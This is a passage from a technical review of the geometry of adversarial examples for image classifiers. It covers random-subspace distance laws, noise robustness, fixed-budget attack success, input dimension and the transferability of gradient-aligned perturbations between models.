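All the means lie between 1.00 and 1.10. In the smallest subspaces, the average distance for VGG-19 was therefore about 10.4 times the nearest distance, compared with a prediction of 10.

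The large standard deviation on MNIST is very close to what a flat boundary would produce. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so a subspace with m = d/100 has about eight dimensions. The share of a fixed direction that lies in a subspace this small varies a lot from one random subspace to another. The mean is below the two-class prediction, probably because the attacker can choose among nine rival classes. On ImageNet, chance should contribute a standard deviation of only 0.02, but the reported values are three to four times as large. Curvature, rival classes and search errors could each explain the difference.

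Where the law holds this closely, the distance within a random subspace gives little information beyond the nearest distance, and that information is mostly about the shape of the boundary. Apart from chance variation, the two distances rank inputs in nearly the same order.

### How far the experiment supports the theory

Both distances in the experiment come from a search like DeepFool, so both are upper bounds on the true distances. Moosavi Dezfooli describes the subspace version, which uses the same loop but projects the gradient differences onto S before each step. Errors in the two distances can partly cancel in the ratio, but they may not. DeepFool did poorly in the later comparison by Cinà and colleagues, even on an undefended network.

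The search method may also produce some of the agreement. Let g be the difference between two classes' score gradients at the input. The length of DeepFool's first step is the score gap divided by ‖g‖₂ in the whole space, or by ‖P_S g‖₂ inside S. If both searches pick the same class and stop after one step, the ratio of the distance found in S to the distance found in the whole space is ‖g‖₂/‖P_S g‖₂. For a random subspace, this ratio is about √(d/m) whatever the shape of the boundary.

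DeepFool usually stops within three steps, so this could affect many images. The search stops only after the label changes, so a boundary does exist within the reported distance. But if that boundary were much nearer, the search could step over it and still return the predicted ratio. A stronger test would shorten both perturbations after the label changes, or use one of the more accurate attacks now available.

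Fawzi and colleagues consider κ difficult to estimate in high dimensions, so instead of measuring it they examined two-dimensional slices through the boundary, each containing the nearest-boundary perturbation and one random direction. The boundaries in these slices were nearly flat except at the corners between classes. The curvature in the VGG-F slice would satisfy the condition even at m = d/1,000, but they acknowledge that this curvature is not the κ in their theorem.

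Slices of this kind can easily miss strong curvature. The curvature along a random direction is a weighted average of the curvatures along all the directions in the boundary, so a few strongly curved directions among 150,000 barely affect it. Moosavi Dezfooli shows other slices in which a deep network's boundary curves strongly, and infers that the curvature is large along a small set of directions. Paiton and colleagues later measured less curvature in random subspaces than in adversarial ones.

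These networks may well violate the condition on κ and still follow the law. The theorem has to allow for the sharpest bend in any direction, while a random subspace contains only a small part of each sharply bent direction. The good fit in the table is evidence that boundaries are nearly flat along typical random directions, which is a weaker property than a small κ.

The law also depends on the subspace being random. Moosavi Dezfooli computed the normalised ratio for a ResNet-50 network on 1,000 ImageNet images, restricting perturbations to bands of spatial frequency. Low-frequency bands contain smooth changes across the image, and high-frequency bands contain fine texture. The ratio was low in the low-frequency bands and rose with frequency, so the boundary can be much closer, or farther away, within a subspace chosen for its visual structure than within a random one.

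Fawzi and colleagues also built a subspace from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". It had about one dimension for every 228 dimensions of the image space. Adding a combination of these words, too faint to see, changed a network's label for an image from "potflower" to "pineapple". They note that their theory does not cover this subspace.

### Uniform and Gaussian noise

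For m = 1, the law concerns the distance to the boundary along a random line. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) instead define the distance as the smallest noise scale that changes the label in a chosen share of random draws, such as 1.5%.

For a linear classifier and noise drawn uniformly from an ℓp ball, they prove that this distance exceeds the nearest distance in the same norm by a factor of

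d^(1/p) · ‖w‖_p′ / ‖w‖₂, where 1/p + 1/p′ = 1,

up to constants that depend on the chosen share. For p = 2 the factor is √d, as before. For p = ∞ it depends on the weights. It is √d when all the weights have the same magnitude, but only 1 when the classifier uses a single coordinate, because the noise in all the other coordinates is then irrelevant. If the direction of w is random, the factor is of order √d for every p above 1, and about √(2d ln d) for p = 1.

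The covariance matrix Σ of Gaussian noise describes how strong the noise is in each direction. When the variances add up to 1, the factor is ‖w‖₂/‖√Σ w‖₂. It equals √d if the noise is equally strong in all directions, and is larger if the noise falls mainly in directions that barely affect the scores.

Franceschi and colleagues replace the curvature condition with a local one. Around the boundary point nearest to the input, the boundary must lie between two parallel planes, each separated from that point by γ times the input's distance to the boundary. This must hold as far out as the noise reaches, and it changes the limits by factors of 1 − γ and 1 + γ. The boundary need not be smooth, and it can bend sharply outside this region. Their results also hold if the condition is met only with high probability, so a few sharply curved directions need not invalidate them.

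They first tested a linear classifier that separates the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They fitted a single constant, 0.72, to this experiment and used it unchanged to predict the noise that VGG-19 would tolerate on 200 ImageNet images. They report close agreement for every p they tried. For p = 2, their estimate is 0.51√d times the nearest distance, while an exactly flat boundary would give 0.46√d when 1.5% of the draws change the label. Reusing the constant makes this a fairer test than fitting a new one to each network, although the nearest distances again come from DeepFool.

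The Gaussian prediction was less reliable. On 30,000 ImageNet images, Franceschi and colleagues added noise only to nearly white pixels and expected VGG-19 to tolerate noise between ½√d and 2√d times the distance to the nearest boundary. For images with many white pixels, the measured ratio sometimes exceeded the upper limit. They suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so their positions are correlated with the direction of the boundary, while the prediction is based on that direction being random.

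### Comparisons with noise on later networks

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, apply the same geometry in reverse and predict the nearest distance from errors in Gaussian noise. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, and μ the share of noisy copies of an image that the classifier gets wrong. If the boundary is flat,

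nearest distance = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the boundary is 0.23 away. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the noise itself has a typical length of 5.54, more than 20 times that distance.

For each test image, they found the noise level σ that produced a 1% error rate, then compared the distance predicted for a flat boundary with the shortest perturbation PGD could find. The networks included naturally trained, noise-trained and adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, and Inception v3 on ImageNet. Most results were close to the prediction.

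The adversarially trained network departed most from the law. Its boundaries were farther away than its errors in noise implied, so the ratio of the random distance to the nearest distance is smaller than the law predicts. The true departure may be larger than reported, because Ford and colleagues ran PGD with a budget of 1 and recorded any greater distance as 1. But PGD may also have missed some nearer boundaries, which would make the true departure smaller than reported.

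One of their ImageNet examples shows how the prediction can fail for an individual image. At σ = 0.08, Inception v3 labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, it would be 0.246 from the photograph, and an attack aimed at a chosen class found an error at 0.189. An attack free to choose any class found the label "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. If the indri boundary were flat, about 38% of the noisy copies should have crossed it, so it presumably bends away from the image.

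These comparisons cover newer networks than the 2016 experiment, but they use noise in the whole input space rather than searching within subspaces of different sizes. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) varies the subspace dimension on a ResNet50, but it fixes the attack budget and so measures success rates instead of distances.

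## Attack success in a random subspace at a fixed budget

For a perfect attack, the success rate at a budget ε is the share of images whose distance to the decision boundary within the subspace is at most ε. It therefore depends on how these distances vary from image to image as well as on the subspace.

Suppose the ℓ2 distances from a network's images to their nearest decision boundaries range evenly from 0 to 1, and the √(d/m) law holds exactly. With a budget of 1, an attacker who can use the whole space succeeds on every image. In a random subspace with a quarter of the dimensions, all the distances double and the success rate falls to 50%. With 1% of the dimensions, it falls to 10%. With a budget of 2, the attacker with a quarter of the dimensions still succeeds on every image, so the restriction appears to have no effect at that budget.

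In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) call this share the fooling rate of a subspace and prove lower bounds on it for two-class classifiers. The bounds use the margin, the score divided by the length of its gradient, which is also DeepFool's first estimate of the distance to the nearest boundary. If the gradient changes smoothly and the budget is small enough, the average fooling rate of a random subspace is at least the share of inputs with a margin below about ½ε√(m/d), minus correction terms.

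The fast gradient sign method, run inside random subspaces, succeeded at rates above the lower bounds in every case, both on small networks with simulated data and on a LeNet that separates the MNIST digits 0 and 8. These results only weakly test how success changes with m, because a lower bound can hold even when it is far below the actual rate.

### Success as a function of one number

In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues measured how attack success changes with both the subspace dimension m and the budget ε. They used a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet. For each image, they drew a new random subspace, ran 16 steps of PGD inside it, and recorded whether the network misclassified the result. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they tested 32 budgets at each of 32 subspace dimensions.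 On ImageNet, they tested eight budgets at each of eight dimensions, using 10,000 of the 50,000 validation images.

Most of their subspaces are random sets of coordinates. The attacker may change m randomly chosen colour values and must leave the others alone.

For each m, they plotted the success rate against the budget. The curves for different m nearly coincided when they replaced ε with

ε · (m/d)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

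and p is the norm that limits the attack. For ℓ2, q is 2. For ℓ∞, q is 1. This quantity acts as an effective budget: an attacker restricted to m coordinates with budget ε succeeds about as often as an unrestricted attacker with the effective budget. The formula comes from the paper's abstract. An equation in its introduction has the factor the wrong way up, since keeping the success rate constant requires multiplying the budget by (d/m)^(1/q).

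Godfrey and colleagues also report that success drops significantly only when m/d falls below about 10%, a threshold that depends on the budgets they tried. If unrestricted attacks succeed on nearly every image at some budget ε₀, then with a budget of 10ε₀, a restricted ℓ∞ attack keeps that success rate until m/d falls to 10%, and a restricted ℓ2 attack keeps it until m/d falls to 1%. Dohmatob and colleagues cite an attack on ImageNet networks that succeeded more than 98.6% of the time while changing as few as 1,665 random coordinates, about 1.1% of the total.

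### Why the exponent is 1/q

The scaling follows from a linear classifier with two classes. Let w be the difference between their weight vectors, and let the attacker change only the coordinates in a set S. Within an ℓp budget of ε, the largest possible reduction in the current class's lead is

ε‖w_S‖_q, where ‖w_S‖_q = (sum of |w_i|^q over the coordinates in S)^(1/q).

The attack succeeds if this is at least the lead. When S is the whole input, the sum has d terms. When S is a random set of m coordinates, it has m of those terms, and on average they add up to m/d of the total. Taking the q-th root gives ‖w_S‖_q ≈ (m/d)^(1/q)‖w‖_q, so the attack succeeds when

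lead / ‖w‖_q ≤ ε(m/d)^(1/q).

The left side is the distance to the nearest boundary in the chosen norm, and the right side is the effective budget. The success rate is therefore the share of images for which this distance is at most the effective budget.

For ℓ2, the condition becomes nearest distance ≤ ε√(m/d). Multiplying both sides by √(d/m) gives a distance within S of at most ε, which is the √(d/m) law again. The experiment is useful evidence for that law because the original test used DeepFool, whose first step could reproduce the predicted ratio by itself. PGD's steps are set from the budget, without estimating the distance to the boundary. If boundaries in small subspaces were much nearer than predicted, PGD would succeed at smaller budgets and the curves would separate.

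Godfrey and colleagues trained all three networks in the ordinary way. They did not test adversarially trained networks, where Ford and colleagues found the largest departures from the predictions for a flat boundary.

### How the norm changes the cost

The table shows how much more budget an attacker needs to succeed as often with a random subset of the coordinates as with all of them.

| Share of coordinates (m/d) | Factor for ℓ2 | Factor for ℓ∞ | An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 becomes |
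|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2 | 4 | 32/255 |
| 1/10 | 3.2 | 10 | 80/255 |
| 1/25 | 5 | 25 | 200/255 |
| 1/100 | 10 | 100 | 800/255 |

An ℓ∞ attack restricted to a tenth of the coordinates needs ten times the budget, while an ℓ2 attack needs only about 3.2 times. An ℓ∞ budget limits each coordinate separately, so the attacker cannot transfer the change allowed on the other 90% to the coordinates that remain. An ℓ2 budget limits the perturbation's total length, so the attacker can put all of it into those coordinates.

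The last row is impossible for real images, because no colour value can change by more than 255/255. An attack that needs a budget of 8/255 with all the coordinates reaches this limit at m/d = 8/255, or about 3%. In practice it reaches the limit at a larger m/d, because most pixels are neither black nor white and so can't change by the full 255/255. The scaling must break down by that point. For a network that fails at a much smaller budget, the scaling can hold in much smaller subspaces.

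Godfrey and colleagues suggest using the formula to estimate the risk from an attacker who controls 50 of a model's 500 inputs. Under an ℓ∞ limit, that attacker should succeed about as often as one who controls all 500 with a tenth of the budget. But this estimate assumes the 50 inputs are chosen at random. A real attacker might control one particular sensor, which the model could depend on heavily or hardly at all.

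### Coordinates and rotated subspaces

Restricting an attack to a random set of coordinates can give different results from restricting it to a randomly rotated subspace of equal dimension. Consider a linear classifier that uses only one coordinate. A random tenth of the coordinates includes that one with 10% probability, so the attacker needs no extra budget for about 10% of the images and cannot succeed on the rest with any budget. In a rotated subspace with m = d/10, the √(d/m) law applies, so the attacker needs about 3.2 times the ℓ2 budget for nearly every image.

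The close match between the curves therefore suggests that these networks' sensitivity is spread over many pixels. Godfrey and colleagues also tried uniformly random rotated subspaces, but only on MNIST with ℓ2 budgets, where the results were similar. They may not have repeated this on ImageNet because a basis for just one rotated subspace with 10% of the dimensions has over two billion entries, or about 9 gigabytes in single precision.

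The derivation for other norms also assumes that moving between m coordinates and the subspace preserves the norm. Rotations preserve the ℓ2 norm but not the ℓ∞ norm. For example, rotating (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, 0.71), which reduces the ℓ∞ norm from 1 to about 0.71. The workshop version of *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* acknowledges this and limits the derivation for norms other than ℓ2 to subspaces spanned by coordinates.

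ℓ∞ attacks scale differently in rotated subspaces than in coordinate subspaces. If all the weights have the same magnitude, an attacker who scales the projection P_S w to fit the ℓ∞ budget needs at most about √(d/m) · √(2 ln d) times the unrestricted budget. At ImageNet's dimension and m/d = 1/1,000, that is about 155 times, compared with 1,000 times for a random set of coordinates. The exponent 1/q for ℓ∞ therefore applies to an attacker who can change only some pixels, not to random subspaces in general.

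### The ℓ1 norm

The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to the coordinates. With p = 1, 1/q is 0, so the formula predicts that success does not depend on m. In the linear model, the best ℓ1 attack uses its whole budget on the coordinate with the largest weight. A random subset usually excludes that coordinate, so the attacker has to change the coordinate with the largest remaining weight.

Godfrey and colleagues estimate this loss by treating the weights as normal random variables. For ImageNet, their estimate implies that an attacker limited to 1% of the coordinates needs about 1.3 times the budget. On MNIST, the measured ℓ1 curves approached a common limit once m/d reached about 10%, as the simple formula predicts. The correction improved the fit in the smallest subspaces but was too large in somewhat larger ones.

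The ℓ1 results for the other two datasets are less trustworthy. Attack success fell at the largest budgets, which cannot happen with a perfect attack because a larger budget still allows every smaller perturbation. Godfrey and colleagues suspect a problem with the optimiser. They also tried changing one coordinate per step, but this failed on ImageNet, possibly because 16 steps can change at most 16 of the 150,528 coordinates.

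### Measuring success correctly

A PGD step that is too small can make restricted attacks look weaker than they are. Sixteen steps of 2/255 cannot change any coordinate by more than 32/255, so an attack with a budget of 80/255 could use less than half of it. Attacks in small subspaces need the largest budgets, so a fixed step size would understate their success the most.

Godfrey and colleagues found that some standard step sizes kept the attack from using its full budget, so they chose larger ones that let it do so. They treated the successive steps as a random walk, in which T steps cover about √T times the length of one. For ℓ2 they doubled the resulting step size, which gives 2ε/√16 = ε/2 for 16 steps. Their ℓ∞ step size also depends on m.

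Their success rates also include images that the network misclassifies without any attack. The ResNet50 had a validation accuracy of about 72.8%, so the success rate against it is around 27% at a budget of zero. A reported rate of 50% would mean the attack changed the label of only about 31% of the correctly classified images. The starting rate is about 8% for the CIFAR-10 network and 1% for the MNIST network. Each network's starting rate is the same for every m, so it does not affect whether the curves coincide, but it makes the success rates in very small subspaces look higher.

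### Varying the input dimension itself

Godfrey and colleagues conclude that an attack restricted to m dimensions is effectively equivalent to an unrestricted attack on m-dimensional data. The equivalence holds only if the weights stay the same, but networks with fewer inputs usually have larger weights.

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) calculate how the effect of an ℓ∞ perturbation depends on the number of inputs. Standard initialisation gives a neuron with d inputs weights of typical magnitude 1/√d, so a perturbation of size ε can shift its output by about ε · d · 1/√d = ε√d. Restricting an attack on a fixed network to 1% of the coordinates divides the shift by 100, but initialising a new network with 1% of the inputs divides it by only 10. They prove the √d growth for many standard architectures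 at initialisation. In their experiments, this growth persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training but weakened as they penalised large gradients more heavily.

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained 192 networks on three image datasets: vegetable seeds, food, and AI-generated pictures labelled with the generator that made them. They reduced the same images to between 64 and 400 pixels a side, so the input dimension d ranged from 12,288 to 480,000. They trained separate networks at each resolution, using four architectures and four training or defence methods.

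For each correctly classified image, they searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the label. They measured its size as the mean squared error (MSE), the squared ℓ2 length divided by d, and reported the MSE at which 90% of the attacks succeeded. The table gives this value and the corresponding ℓ2 length for the most robust network at each resolution.

| Dataset | MSE at 64 pixels | MSE at 400 pixels | ℓ2 length at 64 pixels | ℓ2 length at 400 pixels |
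|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.000316 | 0.0000568 | 1.97 | 5.22 |
| Vegetable seeds | 0.000667 | 0.0000432 | 2.86 | 4.55 |
| AI-generated pictures | 0.0000711 | 0.0000031 | 0.93 | 1.22 |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the input dimension grows. The MSE supports this, falling by a factor of 6 to 23. But the ℓ2 length rises in all three datasets because d grows 39-fold, more than offsetting the fall in MSE. At the higher resolution, the boundary is therefore farther away in ℓ2, even though a typical pixel needs to change less.

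Two simple cases help to interpret these numbers. If a network just averaged each large image down to 64 pixels a side, the required MSE would stay the same. If a perturbation of a given ℓ2 length always caused the same shift, as the initialisation argument implies, and the network's lead over rival classes also stayed constant, the MSE would fall 39-fold. The most robust networks lie between these cases. For some undefended networks, the MSE fell by more than 39-fold. For a ResNet-50 on the AI-generated pictures, it fell about 130-fold, and the ℓ2 length fell from 0.29 to 0.16.

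The comparison is cleanest for the food images, where an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust network at every resolution. For the AI-generated images, the most robust network at 400 pixels first shrinks its input to 224 pixels per side, so much of the added dimension does not reach its main layers.

*BlackboxBench* (2023), which compares attacks that do not need access to a model's internals, also reports less success on lower-dimensional images. It suggests that an attacker confined to fewer dimensions has to move farther to reach the boundary. That argument applies when the classifier is fixed and only the attacker is restricted, but resizing the images also changes the classifier's input. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect of resolution comes from high-dimensional geometry, the images or the networks.

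## Orthogonal directions aligned with the gradient and their transfer between models

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) made the first direct estimate of how many separate directions change the label of a given input, which the success rate in a random subspace does not measure. They wanted to explain why perturbations computed on one model (the source) often transfer to another (the target). They reasoned that the two models' adversarial directions are more likely to overlap if each set spans many dimensions.

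"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" introduces several methods, the most successful of which is the gradient-aligned adversarial subspace (GAAS). GAAS uses the gradient of the loss at an input to construct as many mutually orthogonal perturbations as possible that each raise the estimated loss by a required amount.

### How many orthogonal directions can follow one gradient

Suppose that k orthogonal directions of length 1, u₁ to u_k, each have a cosine of at least α with g. Their squared components cannot add up to more than the squared length of g:

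(u₁·g)² + … + (u_k·g)² ≤ ‖g‖₂².

Each term on the left is at least α²‖g‖₂², so kα² ≤ 1. There can therefore be at most min(1/α², d) such directions.

A simple construction reaches this limit. The diagonal that runs evenly between k coordinate axes, (1, …, 1)/√k, has a cosine of 1/√k with each axis. Rotating the space so that the diagonal points along g keeps the axes orthogonal and gives each one that same cosine with the gradient. Each rotated axis is 60 degrees from the gradient when k = 4 and 81 degrees when k = 44.

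To choose k, GAAS needs a value for α. A perturbation of length ε along u_i raises the linear estimate of the loss by ε‖g‖₂ times the cosine between u_i and g. If the label changes once the loss has risen by γ, then

α = γ / (ε‖g‖₂), and k = ε²‖g‖₂² / γ², rounded down.

For a gradient of length 2, a budget of 5 and a required rise of 2, α is 0.2 and k is 25.

In the latest version of their paper, from May 2017, Tramèr and colleagues print the reciprocal, α = ε‖g‖₂/γ, which gives an impossible cosine of 5 in this example. They also describe the number of directions as proportional to γ and inversely proportional to ε, but it falls with the square of γ and grows with the square of ε. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which later applied GAAS to larger networks, gives the correct relation. The misprint did not necessarily affect the experiments, because when Tramèr and colleagues did not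 know the right γ, they tried several values and kept the one that produced the most misclassified perturbations.

### The count for a flat boundary

For a linear classifier with two classes, the loss gradient points directly toward the boundary. If the input is a distance r from the boundary, a step of length ε whose cosine with the gradient is α brings it εα closer, so the step changes the label if α is at least r/ε. By the lemma, the maximum number of orthogonal directions that all change the label is (ε/r)², rounded down and capped at the input dimension d.

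| Nearest distance r | Directions at ε = 5 | Directions at ε = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 25 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 44 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 25 |

GAAS finds as many directions as any method could on a linear classifier. The classifier has only one boundary, which is perpendicular to the gradient. The 44 vectors in the third row add up to a vector along the gradient, and each works only because it has a small component in that direction. If the classifier stopped responding to the gradient direction, all 44 would fail. The count therefore reflects how near the boundary is rather than how many separate weaknesses the classifier has.

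A neural network's count can differ from (ε/r)² because its boundary can bend and several other classes may be close by. A count well above (ε/r)² for the same image, with r measured by a strong attack, would be evidence of additional weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues do not make this comparison.

### Counts on two pairs of networks

The first experiment used two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, with the shallower one as the source, and the second used two convolutional networks. The ℓ2 budget was 5, which corresponds to a typical change of about 0.18 per pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

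| Average result | Fully connected pair | Convolutional pair |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal directions that fool the source | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Of these, directions that also fool the target | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random samples from the span that fool the source | 99% | 80% |
| Random samples from the span that fool the target | 89% | 63% |

A single flat boundary at a distance of 0.75 would give the average count for the fully connected source, and one at 1.28 would give the average for the convolutional source. The counts vary widely between images. GAAS found over 200 directions for the most vulnerable inputs of the fully connected source.

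In a separate experiment on a similar network, the boundary was on average 1.64 away along the gradient, which corresponds to only nine directions. This does not necessarily conflict with an average of 44, because the count depends on the square of the distance. For example, two images at distances of 0.5 and 2.78 have an average distance of 1.64, but their counts of 100 and 3 average about 51.

About 56% of the directions transferred between the fully connected networks, and 15% between the convolutional ones. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the two models share a significant fraction of their adversarial subspaces. But two linear classifiers with the same boundary would share all 44 directions in the example above, although they would have only one boundary direction in common.

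The number of vectors that transfer also depends on how many GAAS builds. Suppose the source and target models have flat, parallel boundaries, 0.75 and 1 away from the input. With 44 vectors, each moves the input only 0.754 towards the boundaries, so all of them fool the source and none fools the target. With 25 vectors, each moves it exactly 1, and all of them fool both models. Choosing the set that works best on the source can therefore understate how many directions would work on both.

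The abstract of *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* gives the dimension of the adversarial subspace as about 25. This is the average number of directions that transferred between one pair of small MNIST networks at a perturbation budget of 5, not a general property of neural networks. The convolutional pair gave about 2. On a flat boundary, halving the budget would reduce 25 directions to 6. Any such figure should therefore be reported with the dataset, models and budget used.

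Tramèr and colleagues also experimented with DREBIN, a set of Android programs that classifiers sort into malware and harmless software. They reduced each program to 1,000 yes-or-no features and used an attack that could flip up to ten features per perturbation. It succeeded at least once for 89% of the programs and found 42 independent perturbations on average, of which 22 transferred. Flipping ten random features did not raise the error rate. The attack and the kind of limit on perturbations both differed from those used on MNIST, so the similarity between the two sets of counts is probably a coincidence.

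Finding many adversarial directions does not guarantee that they transfer. Tramèr and colleagues tested another attack, developed by Bastani and colleagues, that finds perturbations by linear programming. It could find smaller perturbations in more directions than the fast gradient method, which takes a single step along the gradient. But only 17% of its perturbations transferred, compared with 95% for the fast gradient method. For 70% of the inputs, none of its successful perturbations transferred.

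### Sampling the span

The success rates of 99% and 89% for points drawn from the span suggest a solid region of misclassified inputs. The strength of this evidence depends on how the points were drawn, and Tramèr and colleagues specify only that they sampled randomly, with an ℓ2 norm of 5.

Directions drawn uniformly from the span could not produce these results if the boundary were flat. In a 44-dimensional space, the cosine between a random direction and the gradient has a standard deviation of about 1/√44. A perturbation needs a cosine of at least about that size to reach the boundary, so only about 16% of samples would cross it. Even if the boundary were much nearer, the rate could not exceed 50%, because a perturbation and its opposite cannot both cross the same flat boundary.

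Adding the vectors with non-negative weights instead would make every sample cross a flat boundary. Let the weights be a₁ to a_k, with squares that add up to ε². The sample moves the input (a₁ + … + a_k)/√k towards the boundary. A sum of non-negative numbers is at least the square root of the sum of their squares, so the input moves at least ε/√k, the same distance as with each vector alone.

The reported rates fit non-negative weights much better, although uniform sampling could also produce them if the network's boundaries surround the input. Non-negative weights would also explain why, in the convolutional results, 63% of the samples fooled the target although only 15% of the single directions transferred. Mixing the vectors with random non-negative weights restores most of the gradient. If the weights are the absolute values of normal random variables, a typical mixture moves the input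 about 80% as far towards the boundary as a full step along the gradient. The fast gradient method had a transfer rate of 68% on the same pair of models, close to the 63% for the mixtures.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* points out that adversarial perturbations do not form a subspace, since a subspace includes the zero vector, which leaves the input unchanged. It proposes the word "cone" instead. The distinction matters a lot for a flat boundary, because the perturbations that work all lie on one side of it.

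### Clipped pixels

Paiton and colleagues also object that Tramèr and colleagues clip every pixel of a perturbed digit to the valid range from 0 to 1 before passing the digit to the network, which can change the perturbation's direction. When Paiton and colleagues applied the method to 100 MNIST images, they found no pair of exactly orthogonal vectors after clipping. They conclude that the dimension counts are based on ill-defined subspaces.

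MNIST is especially prone to this problem because more than 80% of the pixels in an average digit are exactly black or exactly white. A black pixel can only become brighter, so clipping removes every negative change there and makes the perturbations overlap. On an entirely black image, two unrelated random perturbations would be about 71 degrees apart after clipping instead of 90.

The lemma's limit of 1/α² no longer applies to the clipped vectors, and directions that partly overlap can be counted as separate. Still, each vector counted did fool the network, and the clipped vectors may span as many dimensions as before. Repeated nearest-boundary search avoids this problem by searching only within the pixel limits.

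### Distances between two models' boundaries

Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far apart two models' boundaries are. From a test input, they moved in a fixed direction until the source changed its label, then did the same for the target. The difference between the two lengths is the distance between the boundaries in that direction. They used three kinds of direction:

- the adversarial direction, which the fast gradient method finds on the source
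- the between-class direction, towards the nearest test input with a different label
- the random direction, towards an input drawn uniformly from the whole input range, which they redrew until the source gave it a different label

The third direction differs from a random subspace with m = 1 because the redrawing guarantees that the source's label changes somewhere along the line. On MNIST, the line also runs from a mostly black digit towards grey noise.

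They compared a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network. The boundaries were nearest in the adversarial direction, farther in the between-class direction and farthest in the random direction. In all three directions, the distance between two models' boundaries was, for most pairs, smaller than the distance from the input to the source model's boundary. In the between-class direction on MNIST, for example, the logistic regression's boundary was about 4 from the input, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 from the logistic regression's. With the support vector machine as the source, the distances between boundaries in the adversarial direction were considerably larger, which they attribute to how their implementation handles multiple classes.

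The distance between the two models' boundaries is more direct evidence about transfer than the GAAS counts, because it measures how far a perturbation must overshoot the source's boundary to reach the target's. For two neural networks, the source's boundary was on average 1.64 away in the adversarial direction, and the target's boundary was 0.32 from the source's. A perturbation of length 1.96 would therefore be enough in a typical case, which is well within the budget of 5.

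When the target was an adversarially trained network, the distance between the boundaries rose from 0.32 to 0.63, and the length needed was 2.27, still less than half the budget. Tramèr and colleagues infer that adversarial training left the boundary in roughly the same place and mainly made the gradient less useful to an attacker. That holds for the network they tested, but Paiton and colleagues find that boundaries are farther away in their adversarially trained networks than in naturally trained ones.

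These figures are averages, so some perturbations of length 2.27 would fail. They also apply only to the directions tested. If two flat boundaries are parallel and 0.32 apart, the distance between them along one of 44 gradient-aligned directions is 0.32 × √44, or about 2.1. A perturbation in that direction can easily cross the first boundary without reaching the second.

### When adversarial examples transfer and when they do not

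Two models can be vulnerable to the same perturbation because of their training data. Tramèr and colleagues trained four kinds of model to separate the MNIST digits 3 and 7. They then shifted each image a distance of 4 towards the other class, along the line between the average 3 and the average 7. This perturbation uses no information about any of the models.

| Model | Accuracy before the shift | Accuracy after the shift |
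|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

This shift provably transfers between models under two main conditions. The model's final layer must rely on the difference between the class averages, and the layers before it must roughly preserve the direction of the shift. All the models met the first condition. Only the convolutional network failed the second, and it still misclassified 24% of the shifted images. A single direction in the data can therefore make adversarial examples transfer between very different models, even if those models don't share a large adversarial subspace.

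Tramèr and colleagues also constructed a dataset on which adversarial examples fail to transfer. Linear and quadratic models trained on the original 3s and 7s both exceeded 98% accuracy, and over 60% of fast gradient perturbations of length 4 transferred between them. They then altered two pixels at the centre of every image, giving them opposite signs in 3s and matching signs in 7s. A linear model cannot use this pattern, because neither pixel is informative without the other. A quadratic model can use the product of the two values, whose sign gives the class.

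Both models were still easy to fool after training on the altered images. The usual fast gradient perturbation fooled the linear model, and changing whether the two central pixels had matching signs fooled the quadratic one, but neither perturbation worked on the other model. This refutes the hypothesis that adversarial examples must transfer between any two accurate but vulnerable models. It provides little evidence about how often transfer fails in practice, because negative pixel values do not occur in ordinary images.

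*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) compared gradients across larger networks, including the ImageNet model VGG-16, and found them almost orthogonal for most images, which complicates the idea of shared gradient directions. The gradients could still overlap usefully. Unrelated directions in 150,528 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.0026, so a cosine of 0.05 would look close to zero but be about 19 times as large as chance. Along a direction with that cosine to the target model's gradient, a flat boundary would be 20 times as far away as its nearest point, compared with several hundred times for a random direction.

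The gradient at the input can also differ greatly from the direction of an attack's final perturbation. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* measured an average cosine of 0.13 between one-step and multi-step perturbations of the same image on the ImageNet network Inception v3. Such low agreement within one model makes weak agreement between two models' gradients less surprising.

*Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) deliberately trained VGG-16 networks to have gradients that differed, by varying amounts, from those of an ordinary network. As the gradients became less aligned, perturbations computed on the ordinary network fooled the new networks less often. This supports the idea that aligned gradients help perturbations transfer. The training does not protect a network against an attacker who has access to it and can follow its gradient.

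### GAAS on ImageNet networks

Tramèr and colleagues left open how to build the largest set of orthogonal perturbations under an ℓ∞ budget. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* solved this for certain values of k, including 4, 16, 36, 64 and 100, using square tables of +1s and −1s with orthogonal rows and equal row sums. For k = 4, the rows are

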